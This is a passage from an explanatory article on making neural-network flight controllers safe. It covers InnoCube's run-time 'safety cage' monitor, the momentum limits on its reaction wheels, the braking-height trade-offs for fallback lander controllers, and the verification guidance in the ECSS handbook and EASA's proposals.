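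A polynomial in the starting mass also doesn't account for other kinds of error. When researchers later compared cloning with reinforcement learning in Monte Carlo campaigns, another cloned controller for landing on Psyche failed every mission that included thrust errors.

### A safety cage

Engineers can also accept that the network may fail and limit the damage. A *run-time monitor* is simple onboard logic that watches the controller and switches it off or replaces it when a limit is crossed. InnoCube's "safety cage" is such a monitor and follows the design in the ECSS handbook.

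Djebko and colleagues started with a failure analysis, listing what could go wrong and how bad it would be. The main danger was that a faulty controller would use the reaction wheels to spin the satellite faster than 20° per second. This could strain its flexible antennas, disrupt communication and make it harder to keep the solar panels pointed at the Sun. Switching off a fast wheel could also make the satellite spin too fast, because the wheel passes its momentum to the satellite as the wheel slows. A wrong command to the magnetic coils could do the same if it lasted long enough.

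From this analysis they derived limits on the wheels' speed and acceleration, on the satellite's rotation rate and on the length of each experiment. The wheel limit restricts how fast the network can spin the satellite, whatever it commands. If everything starts at rest, momentum is conserved:

satellite's rotation rate = wheel speed × (wheel's inertia / satellite's inertia)

At the limit of 1,500 revolutions per minute, the satellite would turn at about 12° per second on two of its axes. On the third axis, where the satellite is much easier to turn, the limit is only 700, but that still allows about 24° per second. The monitor therefore has to check the satellite's rotation rate as well.

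The monitor runs in parallel with the controller and compares the satellite's sensor readings with the limits. If a reading exceeds its limit, the software disables the controller and stops sending commands to the wheels and coils. After a while it switches off the wheels, and the satellite drifts until an operator resets it. The team later trained the network with a penalty for turning faster than 10° per second, half the monitor's limit, so that the network would rarely trigger a shutdown.

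A monitor also makes testing easier. Suppose the network exceeds a limit on one flight in 100, and the monitor fails to stop it one time in 10,000. Harm then occurs on one flight in a million. Testers can check the two rates separately with about 300 and 30,000 trials, while demonstrating the combined rate directly would take about 3 million. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the network does. If both rely on the same gyroscope, a false reading could make the network exceed the limit and also hide the rotation from the monitor. On the Schiaparelli lander, misinterpreted sensor data corrupted the estimates that the lander's own checks depended on.

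### Fallbacks for a falling rocket

InnoCube's fallback is to do nothing, which works because a tumbling satellite is in no immediate danger. InnoCube has solar panels on all four long sides and collects more energy than it uses while drifting. A rocket on its final approach would crash if the monitor switched off the engine, so another controller has to land it from whatever position, speed and tilt the network has left it in.

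The monitor also has to act while a landing is still possible. A vehicle falling at speed v that can brake with deceleration a, and whose backup takes t seconds to respond, needs a height of at least

h = v²/(2a) + v·t

The lander with thrust 1.5 times its weight, falling at 50 m/s, needs 255 m to brake to a stop. A half-second delay adds 25 m. If the lander may be 10% heavier than expected, the braking distance rises to 350 m, so a monitor that allows for both the extra mass and the delay would intervene at 375 m. But a network that brakes efficiently would still be falling at full speed at that height, so the monitor would interrupt good landings as well as bad ones. ECSS describes the same trade-off, in which tightening the cage restricts what the network can do and loosening it lets dangerous commands through.

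Whether the monitor helps depends mostly on how often the backup lands successfully. Chowdhury and Joshi's network fails on about 3.3% of landings. Suppose a monitor catches all of these in time but also interrupts another 2% of all flights that would have succeeded. The backup then takes over on 5.3% of flights. If it lands 90% of them, the overall failure rate drops to about 0.5%. If it lands only 30%, perhaps because it often takes over at a steep tilt, the failure rate rises to 3.7%, which is worse than with no monitor.

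ECSS also warns that a vehicle may pass through further unsafe states while the backup brings it under control. Engineers can measure this risk with a campaign that forces a handover at a random moment in every rollout, much as the Ares I team forced equipment faults.

The ECSS handbook gives a related example, in which a network estimates a lunar lander's height. An error in the estimate can make the engine fire too early, which wastes fuel, or too late, which destroys the lander. The handbook suggests adding independent height sensors and running a conventional algorithm alongside the network, then giving the conventional estimate more weight near the ground because it is more robust. The rule for settling disagreements then also becomes critical, as it was on Schiaparelli.

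### What regulators ask for

Europe's rules for learned functions in aircraft are at an early stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, meant to maintain the current level of safety. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover AI that assists people (level 1) and AI that works with them (level 2). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the different areas of aviation. A network that lands a vehicle without human supervision would probably belong to level 3, which covers more autonomous systems.

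EASA's existing rule for automatic landing, which requires flight tests to validate the simulation, remains the most concrete guide to what simulation can contribute.

For spacecraft, the ECSS handbook gives guidance, not binding requirements. It says that the existing European software standards suit deterministic control algorithms and are not enough to verify machine learning for critical uses. Its scope depends on how critical the software is:

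| Worst effect of a failure | No backup | With an approved backup |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of life | A | B |
| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C |
| Major damage to the mission | C | D |

The handbook excludes category A, so it would not cover a network that landed a crew with no backup. Adding a backup moves the network to category B. Any software in the backup then belongs to category A and has to meet the strictest conventional standards, but engineers can inspect and test it more thoroughly than the network. On an uncrewed lander whose crash would only end the mission, the network is in category B even without a backup.

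The handbook mainly covers supervised and unsupervised learning, but InnoCube's engineers applied its safety cage to a network trained by reinforcement learning. It recommends a failure analysis for the whole system, and tests on inputs unlike the training data to see whether the backup responds correctly. It also describes Monte Carlo sampling and subset simulation as ways to estimate, with a stated confidence, how likely the system is to behave as specified. ECSS expects better verification methods to eventually allow some learned functions to operate without a cage.

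ECSS also gives advice for after launch, when an engine may fail or a sensor may age, exposing the network to conditions it never trained on. It recommends recording the network's inputs and how close its outputs come to the cage's limits. Engineers can compare the recorded inputs with the ranges in the original test campaign to find out when the vehicle has left the conditions under which its success rate was measured. ECSS also advises against replacing a working network all at once with an updated one, because the new network might perform worse.
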